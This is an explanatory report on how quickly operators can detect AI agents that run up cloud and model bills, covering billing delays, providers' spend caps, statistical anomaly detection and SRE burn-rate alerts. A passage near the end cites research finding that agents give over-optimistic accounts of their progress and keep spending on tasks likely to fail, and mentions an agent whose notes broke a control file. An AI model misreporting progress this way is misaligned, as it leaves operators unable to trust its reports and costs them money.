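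An invoice has to be complete and correct, but some of the facts that determine a price aren't known until after the usage. Google gives a discount to customers who run certain machines throughout the month, so the final price of an hour on the 3rd can depend on whether the machine is still running on the 28th. AWS may post some large customers' discounts days or weeks after the month ends, according to Cloudaware's *Data Health & Freshness*. Microsoft closes a billing period up to 72 hours after it ends and treats every figure before then as an estimate.

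Frequent updates also cost money. In September 2025 the data company Snowflake began letting customers refresh their budgets every hour, but Snowflake's *Sep 25, 2025* (2025) notes that this increases the budget's own computing charges. The extra refreshes are of little use for a monthly invoice. They also matter less when people are buying, because a person rarely rents the same set of servers repeatedly in one afternoon.

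These reasons justify slow invoices better than they justify slow alerts. An estimate that was wrong by 30% would still have exposed the $14,000 day within its first hour. Microsoft's anomaly detection already works from usage data that hasn't been priced yet, though it runs only once a day. A provider could calculate an approximate total for alerts separately from the exact bill, which is roughly what Google began doing for AI services in 2026.

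### Limits on spending with model providers

OpenAI's API responses can include the number of tokens used, according to *Reviewing API usage and costs*, so an operator's program can keep a running total without waiting for a bill. The total will miss calls that bypass the program, like those from the Codex scripts that dev112 discovered. OpenAI's usage dashboard lags somewhat, but the company doesn't say by how much.

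Anthropic stated in 2025 that usage and cost data typically appeared within five minutes. In that time, the DN42 agent would have spent $23 at its usual rate, and the accounting agent that spent about $50,000 in under an hour would have spent more than $4,000. Anthropic now labels the interface that reports this data "legacy" and directs new users to another one. According to Anthropic's *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API*, data for Enterprise customers refreshes every four hours, may take up to 24 hours to appear and can change for 30 days. Operators who rely on that data face much the same delay as customers of the big clouds.

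Fast reporting can also fail. Anthropic's *Outage in Usage Reporting* (2026) records a disruption that lasted more than eight hours on 3 and 4 March. A monitoring rule that treated missing data as zero spending would have sent no alerts during that time.

OpenAI offers spend alerts, which only notify, and a hard limit, which customers have to switch on. Once spending reaches the hard limit, requests fail until the customer raises it or the next month begins, according to OpenAI's *Spend limits*. A little extra spending can get through before the limit takes effect.

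OpenAI added this hard limit on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), but it had offered one before. In *OpenAI* (2024), Willison welcomed caps that rejected requests once a project had used up its monthly amount. Customers later complained in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* that their monthly limit had turned into an alert. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one customer reports spending $1,800 on a project capped at $1,000, and others disagree about whether the caps had stopped working days earlier or a year earlier.

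The hard limit returned three days after the Codex scripts ran up dev112's bill. If dev112's $600 alert had been a hard limit, the July total would have been about $210 lower.

Prepaid credit is a less dependable limit. OpenAI's *How can I set up prepaid billing?* warns that the company may cut off access late, leaving a negative balance. Automatic top-ups are on by default, so the credit may never run out unless the customer turns them off or sets a monthly maximum.

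Anthropic blocks requests when a customer reaches either their own limit or the company's standard monthly spending cap. Customers can set a limit for the whole organisation or for one workspace, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The standard cap is $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier, though customers with custom arrangements have none. At $178 an hour, the highest estimate for the market-research loop, an agent would reach the lowest cap in under three hours if the customer had spent nothing else that month. At $50,000 an hour, the accounting agent would reach the highest cap in about four hours.

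Google was later to introduce spending limits for its Gemini API, the service through which programs use its models. It launched monthly caps for individual projects on 16 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). Caps tied to customer tiers followed in April, and in July Google extended project caps to its main billing system as a public preview. Under that preview, Google sends emails at 50% and 80% of the cap but blocks new use only at 100%.

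Google's July spending caps avoid most of the billing delay by using estimated costs at list prices. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. The customer still pays for any usage before the block, and requests already under way are allowed to finish.

### What a hard stop can break

Blocking is riskier for customers than notifying, as OpenAI warns in its instructions for hard limits, because it can interrupt a product that people are using. Suppose a company spends $100 a day on its chatbot and sets a monthly cap of $4,000. If a runaway agent starts spending $272 an hour at the start of the second day, it will use up the remaining $3,900 in a little over 14 hours. The cap then stops the agent, but it also takes the chatbot offline for the rest of the month unless somebody raises the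 limit.

Cost estimates can be wrong. Google's caps ignore discounts, so a customer who pays 30% below list price and sets a $1,000 cap gets blocked after spending $700. Billing errors would be worse. PPC Land reports that a 2025 fault left some developers with bills above $70,000 for services they had never used. A hard cap based on those figures would have cut off customers who had done nothing unusual.

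Some customers don't want limits. When Google announced its April caps and told customers to plan ahead to avoid disruption, Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, asked why the company couldn't just charge its customers.

Each of Google's caps covers only one service in one project, deletes nothing, and leaves rented servers and storage running. These limits reduce the damage a cap could do, but they also mean the caps would not have stopped an agent like DN42's. Only four services can be capped, and ordinary server rental isn't one of them. Google Cloud plans to add more services, while AWS's and Microsoft's budget documentation gives no date for faster data.

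Google's cap can also stop protecting anyone who mistakes a runaway for normal traffic. Once someone lifts the cap to restore service, it will not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.

A limit on each run avoids some of these problems because it can stop one agent without stopping the company's other software. AWS added cost controls to AgentCore, its Bedrock service for agents, on 6 August 2026. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, describes them as limits on a single run, unlike the monthly limits from OpenAI and Google. Baker also points out that each company's limit covers only what that company bills. An agent that uses one provider's model and another provider's servers can stay under its model limit while the server bill keeps growing.

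## How quickly can anomaly detection on cost data raise an alarm?

Anomaly detection flags spending that is unusual for the account and the time, so it can raise an alarm long before a runaway agent reaches a budget or a cap. Standard statistical methods would detect an expensive runaway within minutes if the cost data were updated every minute, but when the data comes as a daily total, they can't detect even an obvious runaway until that total arrives.

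We can compare the methods more easily using a hypothetical operator whose agents together spend an average of $1 a minute, with a standard deviation of 50 cents. We assume for now that the variation follows a bell curve and that each minute's spending is independent of the last. The operator will tolerate one false alarm every 30 days (43,200 minutes).

### Fixed thresholds

The simplest rule sends an alert whenever a single reading exceeds a set amount. To get only one false alarm in 43,200 readings, the operator must set the threshold at $3.04 a minute, about four standard deviations above the average. An agent spending at the DN42 rate of $272 an hour adds $4.53 a minute, which pushes the reading over the threshold almost at once.

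A loop that wastes $30 an hour adds only 50 cents a minute, so it triggers the rule only in a minute when other spending is very high. The first such minute comes after nearly 16 hours on average, when the loop has wasted about $470. Lowering the threshold to $2 would cut the wait to about six minutes, but the operator would get 33 false alarms a day.

### Forecasts with a tolerance band

Many companies spend more on weekdays than at weekends, so a fixed threshold that suits a Tuesday is too high for a Sunday. A forecasting rule instead uses a range that is updated for each period. The FinOps Foundation's *Managing Cloud Cost Anomalies*, a guide from an industry body for people who manage cloud spending, describes fitting a model to past costs, predicting a range for the next period and flagging any cost outside it. In its simplest example, the range is the average of the last seven days,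 plus or minus three standard deviations.

If costs follow the same pattern every week, the rise after the weekend can't set off this rule, because the seven days always include the previous Monday. The guide's warning that the rule might raise a false alarm every Monday therefore doesn't apply to a perfectly regular week. The weekly swing does more harm by widening the range of costs the rule treats as normal. If a company spends $1,000 on each weekday and $400 on each weekend day, the upper limit is about $1,700, so an agent could waste $1,300 on a Saturday without an alert. The Friday runaway, at $40 an hour, would have added only $960 to the costs on each weekend day, so this rule would never have flagged it.

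A seasonal forecast compares Saturdays with earlier Saturdays. If Saturday costs normally have a standard deviation of $40, an extra $960 puts the day's cost 24 standard deviations above the forecast. But the model needs more history. The FinOps Foundation suggests at least two full cycles of any pattern, or two weeks for a weekly pattern and two years for an annual one.

The security company Palo Alto Networks built a detector of this kind with Google's help (Patel and Sharma, 2024, *To avoid “bill shocks,” Palo Alto Networks deploys custom AI-powered cost anomaly*). The company trained a forecasting model on 13 months of bills and gave it a calendar of known spikes. When an application's spending exceeds the upper limit, the system calculates the extra cost and alerts the team responsible. In one case it exposed a configuration error that had greatly increased the amount of data a customer's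 system processed. Patel and Sharma give no figures for missed anomalies or false alarms.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Thresholds and forecast ranges usually check each reading separately. A loop that adds 50 cents a minute rarely produces a very unusual reading, but it makes the readings slightly too high on average. The CUSUM method, short for "cumulative sum", adds up these small excesses until the total is convincing evidence of a change. *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* (2013) traces the method to the statistician E. S. Page's 1954 work on industrial quality control.

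CUSUM keeps a running sum S and updates it with each reading:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ℓ(t)), with an alarm when S(t) passes h.

Here ℓ(t) is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the reading's probability during a runaway to its probability in normal operation. It is positive when the reading is more likely during a runaway than in normal operation, and negative when it is less likely. The sum never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't build up a deficit that a later runaway would have to overcome.

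With bell-curve variation, ℓ = δ × (z − δ/2), where z is how many standard deviations the reading is above average and δ is the size of shift the operator wants to detect. The $30-an-hour loop shifts spending by one standard deviation. The operator therefore sets δ to 1, and each reading contributes z − 0.5. Here are six invented readings:

| Minute | Spending | Standard deviations above average | Evidence | Running sum |
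|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.15 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | $0.60 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | $1.80 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | $1.45 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | $2.05 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 6 | $1.20 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.0 |

None of these readings comes near the fixed threshold of $3.04, but the sum is already well above zero.

While the loop runs, readings average one standard deviation above normal, so the sum rises by 0.5 a minute on average. Setting h to ln 43,200 (about 10.7) keeps false alarms at least 30 days apart on average. The sum takes about 10.7 / 0.5 = 21 minutes to reach h, and the loop wastes about $11 in that time instead of $470.

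The same reasoning gives a general formula:

average delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information per sample.

The time between false alarms is counted in samples. Information per sample, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one reading adds during a runaway. If the readings follow a bell curve, it equals δ²/2, where δ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. A shift of three standard deviations, or $90 an hour, provides 4.5 units per reading, so CUSUM detects it in about 2.4 minutes.

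The mathematician Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that this trade-off is close to the best possible. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that he fixed the average time between false alarms and compared methods by their average delay in the worst case. As false alarms become rarer, CUSUM's delay approaches the shortest that any method can achieve. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Allowing one every 300 days instead of every 30 lengthens the time to detect the $30 loop from 21 minutes to 26.

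These delays are averages, and for the $30 loop the standard deviation is about nine minutes. The formula also tends to overstate the delay when the evidence is weak. A more exact approximation gives 18 minutes instead of 21, and for much smaller shifts the formula can be too high by a factor of two.

A bigger practical problem is that the operator has to choose δ beforehand. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) warns that a poor choice can greatly weaken the method. If the operator tunes CUSUM for a $90 loop and gets a $30 loop, the sum tends to fall, and detection takes hours instead of 21 minutes. The opposite mistake delays detection much less: a rule tuned for $30 detects a $90 loop in about 4.3 minutes, only two minutes later than a rule tuned for $90. An operator who can run only one rule should therefore tune it for the smallest runaway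 worth stopping. Lorden also devised a version that tests for every shift above a chosen minimum, and the 2021 paper presents a method that needs no minimum.

### Daily totals and correlated demand

Now suppose the operator gets only daily totals. The $30-an-hour loop adds $720 to a normal total of $1,440. Random ups and downs during the day partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √1,440, or about 38, times that of a single minute. That is about $19, so the extra $720 puts the total 38 standard deviations above normal. A loop that began at noon would add $360, or 19 standard deviations.

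Any sensible rule would therefore detect the loop in the first total. The wait depends on when the data arrives, so better statistics can't shorten it.

In real demand, a busy minute usually follows another busy minute, so each new reading partly repeats the last. If neighbouring minutes have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily with time, each reading carries only a nineteenth of the information an independent one would. CUSUM's delay then grows from 21 minutes to nearly seven hours by the formula, or about four hours by the more exact approximation. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (2012) notes that CUSUM's optimality extends to many such processes if one measures delay in accumulated information instead of clock time. However, operators' costs depend on clock time.

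Correlation can also make daily totals less useful, so per-minute data helps even more when some days are much busier than others. Suppose half the variance in the operator's spending comes from some days being busy throughout and others quiet. Adding up the minutes doesn't average out that half, so the loop's $720 is only 1.4 standard deviations of a daily total. Allowing one false alarm every 30 days, CUSUM would need about three daily totals to detect the loop. With per-minute data, detection would still take about 11 minutes, because the rule could compare spending with spending earlier the same day.

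### One agent among a hundred

An operator that watches only total spending can miss a runaway that would be obvious in the agent's own figures. Suppose 100 similar agents work independently and one agent's spending shifts by ten of its own standard deviations. The standard deviation of the total is √100, or ten, times that of a single agent, so the total shifts by only one standard deviation. A rule applied to the agent's own spending would detect the runaway in the first minute, while CUSUM applied to the total would take about 21 minutes.

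If all the agents get busy at the same times, their fluctuations no longer cancel. The standard deviation of the total can then be up to 100 times that of one agent, in which case the same runaway raises the total by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

Watching 100 agents separately creates 100 chances of a false alarm. To hold the combined rate at one false alarm every 30 days, each agent's rule can have only one every 3,000 days. This adds little delay because the threshold h grows with the logarithm of that interval, rising only from 10.7 to 15.3. A one-deviation shift in a single agent then takes about half an hour to detect, compared with 15 hours or more when watching the total.

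AWS describes the same problem in its own service. If a customer's storage costs jump while its server costs fall by the same amount, a monitor that watches the whole account misses the jump, but one that watches each service separately detects it.

If an agent fans out to 50 helpers, each helper may spend a normal amount, so rules for individual agents won't raise an alarm. Total spending may reveal the fan-out, but charging each helper's costs to the run that started it gives a clearer signal, because that run then costs about 50 times as much as usual. A new run has no history of its own, so the rule has to compare it with earlier runs of the same kind of task.

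By default, cloud bills list costs by service and machine, not by agent or run. Customers can add labels, and AWS says it can monitor up to 5,000 label values separately. But a monitor needs at least ten days of history, so labelling every run would be useless for runs that last an hour. Labelling each long-lived agent would work better. Palo Alto Networks built its own detector partly because it wanted to detect anomalies by application, and some of its applications spread across several Google Cloud projects.

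### Growth that the baseline learns

A cost forecast has to adapt to ordinary growth, or it would soon flag every day as anomalous. Because it adapts, it also misses a runaway agent whose costs rise slowly enough.

If an agent adds $10 more to the bill each day than it did the day before, after 30 days it is wasting $300 a day and has wasted $4,650 in total. Once the growth has lasted a week, each day's spending is $40 above the average of the previous seven days. The steady rise alone gives those seven days a standard deviation of about $21.60, so the $40 gap is less than two standard deviations and the three-deviation rule doesn't raise an alarm. Ordinary fluctuations widen the range the rule allows.

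The result is the same if spending grows by $1,000 a day, because the range widens in proportion to the growth. A steep rise may still trigger the rule in the first few days, before the growth fills the seven-day window. Spending that doubles every day would also trigger it, since each day would be nearly five standard deviations above the average of the previous seven.

CUSUM would detect the $10-a-day growth if the operator froze its baseline beforehand. If daily spending normally has a standard deviation of $20 and the operator accepts one false alarm a year, it would raise an alarm on about the sixth day. But the operator would have to update the frozen baseline by hand whenever the business grew. As a compromise, the operator could run an adaptive rule for sudden changes and compare spending with a frozen baseline once a month.

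Steady waste becomes part of a detector's baseline even more easily. If an agent leaves forty processors running, the detector flags the initial jump in cost, but the baseline then gradually rises to the higher level. An operator who misses the first alerts may not get another.

### AWS Cost Anomaly Detection

AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is a free service that learns a customer's spending patterns and flags unusual increases. AWS says it runs about three times a day on cost data that can be up to 24 hours old. Before May 2024 it ran once a day, and AWS (2024) said the extra runs would make detection up to 30% faster. The delay in the cost data limits the benefit of checking more often.

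Until November 2025, the service compared the costs of an unfinished day with full-day totals from the past, which made a runaway that began in the afternoon look small. According to AWS (2025), it now compares the latest 24 hours with the same 24-hour periods on earlier days.

AWS has turned the service on by default for new users of its cost-reporting tool since 27 March 2023. The default monitor watches each AWS service separately and sends a daily email about anomalies that exceed both $100 and 40% of expected spending. Customers can change these thresholds, but according to AWS, they affect only which anomalies produce an alert, not which are detected. AWS prepares the daily email at midnight UTC, so if the service detects an anomaly at 04:30, AWS doesn't prepare the email until 19.5 hours later. Because the cost data can also be up to a day old, the email can arrive about 48 hours after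 the spending. Customers can get faster alerts by connecting the service to AWS's notification system.

The default settings can also miss a runaway agent in a large account. If a company normally spends more than about $16,300 a day on one service, the DN42 agent's $6,500 a day would add less than 40%, and the default monitor would never send an email.

AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is poorly suited to both of the AWS incidents. It needs ten days of history before it can detect anomalies in a service that is new to the customer. If the DN42 operator had never rented servers before, the run would have ended nine days before detection could begin. In the incident that cost $14,000 in a day, the attackers used Claude models through Bedrock. AWS states that Cost Anomaly Detection doesn't monitor those models because Anthropic is the seller, and advises customers to use budgets instead.

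*What AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is good at and what it's not* (Kodaka, 2026) describes how the service handled a small real anomaly. A network connection began costing an extra $4 to $5 a day on 9 March. Kodaka had set an alert threshold of $20 and chosen daily summary alerts. The service soon listed the anomaly on its dashboard, but the first alert came on 16 March, when the extra cost had reached $28.99.

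The threshold explains only part of that week. At $4 to $5 a day, the extra cost would have passed $20 on about 13 March, so late data and the daily summary probably added another three days or so. With the default threshold of $100, the wait would have been about three weeks, and the service might have started treating the cost as normal before then.

Kodaka deleted the connection on 16 March, but alerts continued every day until 20 March. Kodaka attributes this to the time the model needed to relearn the pattern. Late data could also explain some of the delay, because the reported total kept rising after the deletion, reaching $43.70 on 19 March. Either way, an operator can't use these alerts to confirm that a runaway has stopped.

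### Google's and Microsoft's versions

Google Cloud's standard anomaly detection compares each project's costs with its past spending and reports anomalies the next day. It has been generally available since 30 October 2025, according to the *Cloud Billing release notes*. An earlier version of Google Cloud's instructions required six months of history, but the current version doesn't mention that condition.

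Google can raise an alarm much faster for AI services. Its "early anomalies" cover the Gemini API and Vertex AI, Google's platform for running AI models, and use estimated costs instead of finished billing data. Google introduced them in July 2026, according to Mitchell's *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts* (2026). Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* says alerts should arrive 20 to 40 minutes after the usage. At $50,000 an hour, the accounting agent would spend between $17,000 and $33,000 in that time, so somebody who acted on the alert immediately would save some of the money.

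Google chooses the thresholds for early anomalies, and customers can't change them. Like Google's spending caps, the feature excludes ordinary server rental.

Microsoft's anomaly detection is slower. Azure's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* describes a neural network that predicts each day's usage from 60 days of history. The detection runs 36 hours after the day ends so that the data is complete. A runaway agent therefore goes unflagged for at least 36 hours if it starts just before midnight, and for 60 hours if it starts just after.

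| Service | History needed | Delay | Watches | Default alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 10 days | Up to 24 hours, plus up to 24 for the daily email | Each service; accounts and labels on request | Daily email above $100 and 40% |
| Google Cloud, standard | Not stated; formerly six months | Next day | Each project | Email for each anomaly; thresholds set automatically |
| Google Cloud, early anomalies | Not stated | 20–40 minutes | AI services within a project | Email for each anomaly; fixed thresholds |
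| Azure | 60 days | 36–60 hours | Each subscription | None until the customer creates one |

Independent tools can be faster than the standard services when they read usage directly. DoiT, which sells software for managing cloud costs, checks live usage every 30 minutes. It usually reports anomalies in billing data within 12 hours of costs exceeding its threshold.

### Published evaluations

There is little published evidence on how accurate these detectors are on real bills. The AWS, Google and Microsoft documentation gives no precision or recall figures, and most academic tests use other kinds of data.

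The closest thing to a real cost test is a student project with the medical device company Dexcom. In *Optimizing Cloud Cost Management*, Huang, Wang and colleagues used nearly 829 million rows of Google Cloud billing data from January 2021 to August 2024. They tried two forecasting methods, Prophet, a statistical model from Meta, and an LSTM, a kind of neural network. Dexcom checked the anomalies Prophet flagged, and the students describe them as mostly accurate but give no count. The students tested the LSTM on only three services and acknowledge that it missed some anomalies.

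Prophet's forecasts of the daily total were off by about 6,100 on average, presumably in dollars, while daily costs were in the hundreds of thousands. That error is small relative to the total, but it is nearly as much as the DN42 agent cost in a day, so a similar runaway at a company of Dexcom's size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary forecasting error in the total. The students prefer the LSTM because its error was 0.003, but that figure appears to be on a different scale, so the comparison doesn't show which method forecasts better.

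*Anomaly Detection in a Large-scale Cloud Platform* (2020) reports precision and recall for detecting anomalies in a server's behaviour, not its cost. IBM Cloud recorded the server every ten seconds for 145 days, producing about 1.26 million readings. The detector found every anomalous reading, and about 74% of the readings it flagged were anomalous. The perfect recall is based on only a handful of episodes, four of which lasted between about one and seven minutes. The precision figure counts individual readings, so an operator can't use it to work out what share of alerts would be real.

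Detectors that use logs may do better than those that use bills. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) covers attacks that run up a victim's cloud bill. It describes a system that learned the normal behaviour of cloud programs from detailed logs and detected every type of attack in its test, with a false alarm rate of 0.003. If the system made one decision a minute, that rate would mean about four false alarms a day.

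Labelled cost data is scarce, so Nixtla, which makes forecasting software, generates artificial cloud bills from a fixed cost, changing traffic and random noise. The tester then knows exactly when each anomaly began and can measure the delay in detecting it. But the tester also chooses the noise, and real demand may be much more correlated.

How readily a detector should raise an alarm depends on how often it runs. *Modeling Anomaly Detection in Cloud Services* (2025) simulated a cloud service that adds capacity when a detector reports a performance problem. With frequent checks, the service did nearly as well as possible when the detector favoured precision (fewer false alarms). With infrequent checks, favouring recall (fewer missed problems) worked better. The simulation did not include runaway costs, but the same probably applies to them. If a rule that runs every minute misses a runaway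 agent, it checks again a minute later, whereas a daily rule that misses one leaves it spending for another day.

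## What do the alerting rules of site reliability engineers add?

Much of the spending that anomaly detection flags isn't worth waking anyone for. Site reliability engineers judge a problem's urgency by how quickly it would use up a budget agreed in advance. With live usage data, their rules would page the operator of an agent like DN42's within 15 minutes. Their other main principle, to watch for harm to users instead of its possible causes, works badly for runaway agents unless the operator also measures useful output.

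Site reliability engineering (SRE) began at Google more than 20 years ago. An SRE team sets a service-level objective (SLO), a target for how reliably a service should work over some period. If the SLO is that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days, the other 0.1% may fail, and this allowance is called the error budget. For a service with ten million requests a month, the budget is 10,000 failures. Google's *Implementing SLOs* adds that the organisation should commit, in a formal policy, to basing decisions on the error budget. A team that has used up its budget might stop releasing new features for a while.

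### From a threshold to a burn rate

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* judges an alerting rule by its precision, recall, detection time and reset time. For precision and recall, a problem counts as real only if it uses up a large part of the error budget. Detection time is how long the alert takes to go out, and reset time is how long it continues after the problem is over. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* warns that no team can perfect all four without being overwhelmed by alerts.

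The simplest rule sends an alert when at least 0.1% of requests have failed in the last ten minutes. It detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but ten minutes at a 0.1% error rate use only 0.02% of the monthly error budget. A team could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its objective.

A 36-hour window improves precision, because a problem has to use 5% of the budget before it triggers the alert. A total outage still triggers it in just over two minutes. But the failures stay in the average, so the alert can continue for 36 hours after engineers fix the problem.

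The team could instead wait until the error rate has stayed high for an hour. By then a total outage would have used 140% of the monthly error budget. A service that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten would never trigger the alert, because each recovery restarts the one-hour wait.

Burn rates work better. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three days. The team decides what share of the budget is worth an alert and calculates the threshold:

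burn rate = share of budget used × budget period / window.

If 5% of a 30-day budget in one hour is worth a page, the threshold is 0.05 × 720 / 1 = 36. However, a problem with a burn rate of 35 would never trigger this rule, and it would use up the whole budget in under 21 hours. Google therefore recommends several windows:

| Alert | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Share of budget | On a $3,000 budget |
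|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | $60 |
| Page | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | $150 |
| Ticket | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | $300 |

The burn rate must exceed the threshold in both the long window and the short one, which is one twelfth as long. The short window makes the alert stop soon after the problem does, which for the one-hour rule means about five minutes instead of an hour. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* lists the same windows for pages in its monitoring software. Slow problems get a ticket because they leave time to respond. Google Cloud describes a slow-burn alert as a sign that a team is slightly over plan but not yet in serious trouble.

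### Burn rates for agent spending

The same rules work for agents if dollars replace failed requests. A budget of $3,000 for 30 days allows $4.17 an hour. An agent that spends $272 an hour, like the one on DN42, has a burn rate of 65. It would use up the whole budget in 11 hours at that rate, but it reaches the one-hour threshold of $60 in about 13 minutes.

The next table applies the three rules to several runaways. It assumes that each operator had a $3,000 budget, tracked usage in real time and spent nothing apart from what the runaway spent.

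| Runaway | Cost per hour | Burn rate | First alert | Wasted by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | 12,000 | Page after 4 seconds | $60 |
| DN42 scan | $272 | 65 | Page after 13 minutes | $60 |
| Market-research loop | $93–178 | 22–43 | Page after 20–39 minutes | $60 |
| Friday loop (invented) | $40 | 9.6 | Page after 3 hours 45 minutes | $150 |
| Slow loop (invented) | $10 | 2.4 | Ticket after 30 hours | $300 |
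| Very slow loop (invented) | $2 | 0.5 | None | $1,440 a month |

The operator effectively chooses how much a runaway agent can waste before someone hears about it. The Friday loop would have triggered a page at 01:45 on Saturday, instead of an email that waited until 09:30.

Paging someone would save little of the $3,000, because the accounting agent would spend it all in under four minutes. Google describes the same difficulty with a monthly availability target of 99.999%. A total outage uses up that error budget in 26 seconds, less time than many monitoring systems take to collect their next reading. Google's answer is to make a total outage very unlikely, for example by releasing each change to 1% of users first. An operator can similarly limit how fast an agent spends. At $500 an hour, the $3,000 would last six hours.

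These times depend on live data, which cloud billing systems don't provide. Token counts update fast enough but leave out rented servers, which made up much of the DN42 bill. The operator could estimate server costs by counting the running machines every few minutes and multiplying by their list prices.

The three-day rule needs another change. A healthy service leaves most of its error budget unused, but a company expects to spend most of the money it sets aside for agents. If spending goes exactly to plan, the burn rate stays close to 1 and the operator has a needless ticket open about half the time. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 would prevent these tickets, but the rule would then miss any loop that costs less than $4.17 an hour.

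A large shared budget can hide a runaway. The earlier hypothetical operator's agents normally spend $60 an hour, or $43,200 a month. A runaway that adds $272 an hour raises the burn rate only to 5.5, just below the threshold for the six-hour window, so nobody gets a page. A statistical detector would flag the jump within minutes. Giving each agent its own budget would solve the problem. Unlike a statistical detector, burn-rate rules need no spending history and ignore changes that are unusual but cheap.

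### Why a looping agent looks healthy

SRE teams prefer to page people about symptoms rather than causes. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines a symptom as what is broken and a cause as why. If a website returns errors because its database refuses connections, the errors are the symptom. An alert on the errors catches failures whose causes nobody anticipated, and it doesn't wake anyone over a database fault that affects no users.

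The chapter recommends four "golden signals": latency (how long requests take), traffic, errors and saturation (how close a system is to its capacity). A looping agent can look normal on all four, because its calls succeed at the usual speed and one agent may add little traffic to a busy service.

Part of the trouble is that monitoring tools, according to *FailureAtlas* (2026), count a request as successful if the server returns the right status code quickly enough, whatever the response contains. Bloomberg (2025) presented an SLO of this kind for a language-model service that requires more than 99.9% of calls to return something other than a server error. The session that ran for hours without producing an image could easily have met that target.

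A loop can even lower the error rate. If 2 out of 1,000 calls an hour normally fail and a loop adds 1,000 successful ones, the rate falls from 0.2% to 0.1%.

Google's definition of an error includes responses that report success but have the wrong content, which the chapter says only end-to-end tests can detect. For an agent, such a test has to check whether the work got done. Symptoms in SRE are usually problems that affect users, but a runaway agent may have no users waiting for it, and the harm falls on whoever pays the bill. High spending is therefore itself a symptom, though it can also come from useful work.

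### Measuring useful output

Cost per accepted result can help distinguish waste from higher demand. Suppose a company's agents finish 20 tasks an hour at 50 cents each, and one afternoon spending jumps from $10 to $50 an hour. A burn-rate rule on total spending would treat the jump the same way whatever its cause. But if customers are sending five times as many tasks, each result still costs 50 cents, while if a loop is wasting the extra $40 an hour, each result costs $2.50.

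The calculation must include unfinished runs, because an average over finished tasks would miss a loop that never ends. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, gave the same software task to seven agent programs running five models. They point out that a run that delivers nothing has an unbounded cost per unit of delivered work. Their median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. In *CURA* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer, the average failed task cost 31 cents and the average solved task 8.5 cents. A run that has already cost several times as much as a normal success is therefore worth checking while it is still running.

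Tracking the time since the last accepted result can reveal problems that don't raise costs. In one of Wu's incidents, an agent saved its notes in a file that the surrounding system used for control messages. Every user got empty replies for 13 hours, although each component worked as designed. In another, a new daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it, so there was no log to check. An alert on the age of the last delivered result could have caught both. Wu's system now uses a similar check on its own monitoring program, which had once been down for a week unnoticed. The program regularly updates a file, and a separate job can check the file's age.

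This measure suits agents that finish something every few minutes. For an agent on one long job, it would have to use intermediate results, such as the number of network addresses scanned so far.

The agent shouldn't decide which results count. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading agents in four environments and found that they were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user early. Alier Forment and colleagues ignored the agents' reports and inspected the code repository after each run, for example to see whether a file contained the right change.

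Outside checks can fail too. The researchers originally included a condition that no run could meet, because their own reset routine kept changing the number the condition depended on. An alert based on that check would have flagged every agent as a runaway.

Some work has no obvious unit of output. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared token use with commits (saved code changes) for 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains over five weeks. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spending at the 10th. The heaviest spenders were largely the same people throughout, but the engineers with the highest cost per commit were not, so even an engineer's own past cost per commit is a poor baseline.

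An alert on days without a commit would work no better, since those days accounted for at least a quarter of all tokens. Some of those tokens may have been wasted, but JetBrains employees also reported using agents for research, planning and data analysis, which may not lead to a commit.

As a compromise, *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, suggests running two budgets, a fast one that uses a proxy measure for live alerts and a slower one based on graded samples of output, updated weekly. The grading shows when the proxy no longer reflects quality. The proxy could be cost per accepted result, and people could review a sample of the accepted results each week.

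### Bursts, small budgets and new tasks

Suppose an agent on a $3,000 budget runs a planned job every week that costs $100 an hour for three hours. The job triggers a page after 36 minutes each time, although four such jobs cost only $1,200 a month. Google advises teams to filter out conditions known to be harmless, such as test deployments. The operator could exclude the weekly job from the general rule and give it its own budget of $350, so the job would still have a limit if it ran away.

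Sometimes the budget itself is wrong. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, an average burn rate of 3. If the spending was steady, the three-day rule applied to each month's share of the budget would have opened a ticket after one day. That ticket would have been useful to whoever set the budget, but it would not have meant that an agent had run away.

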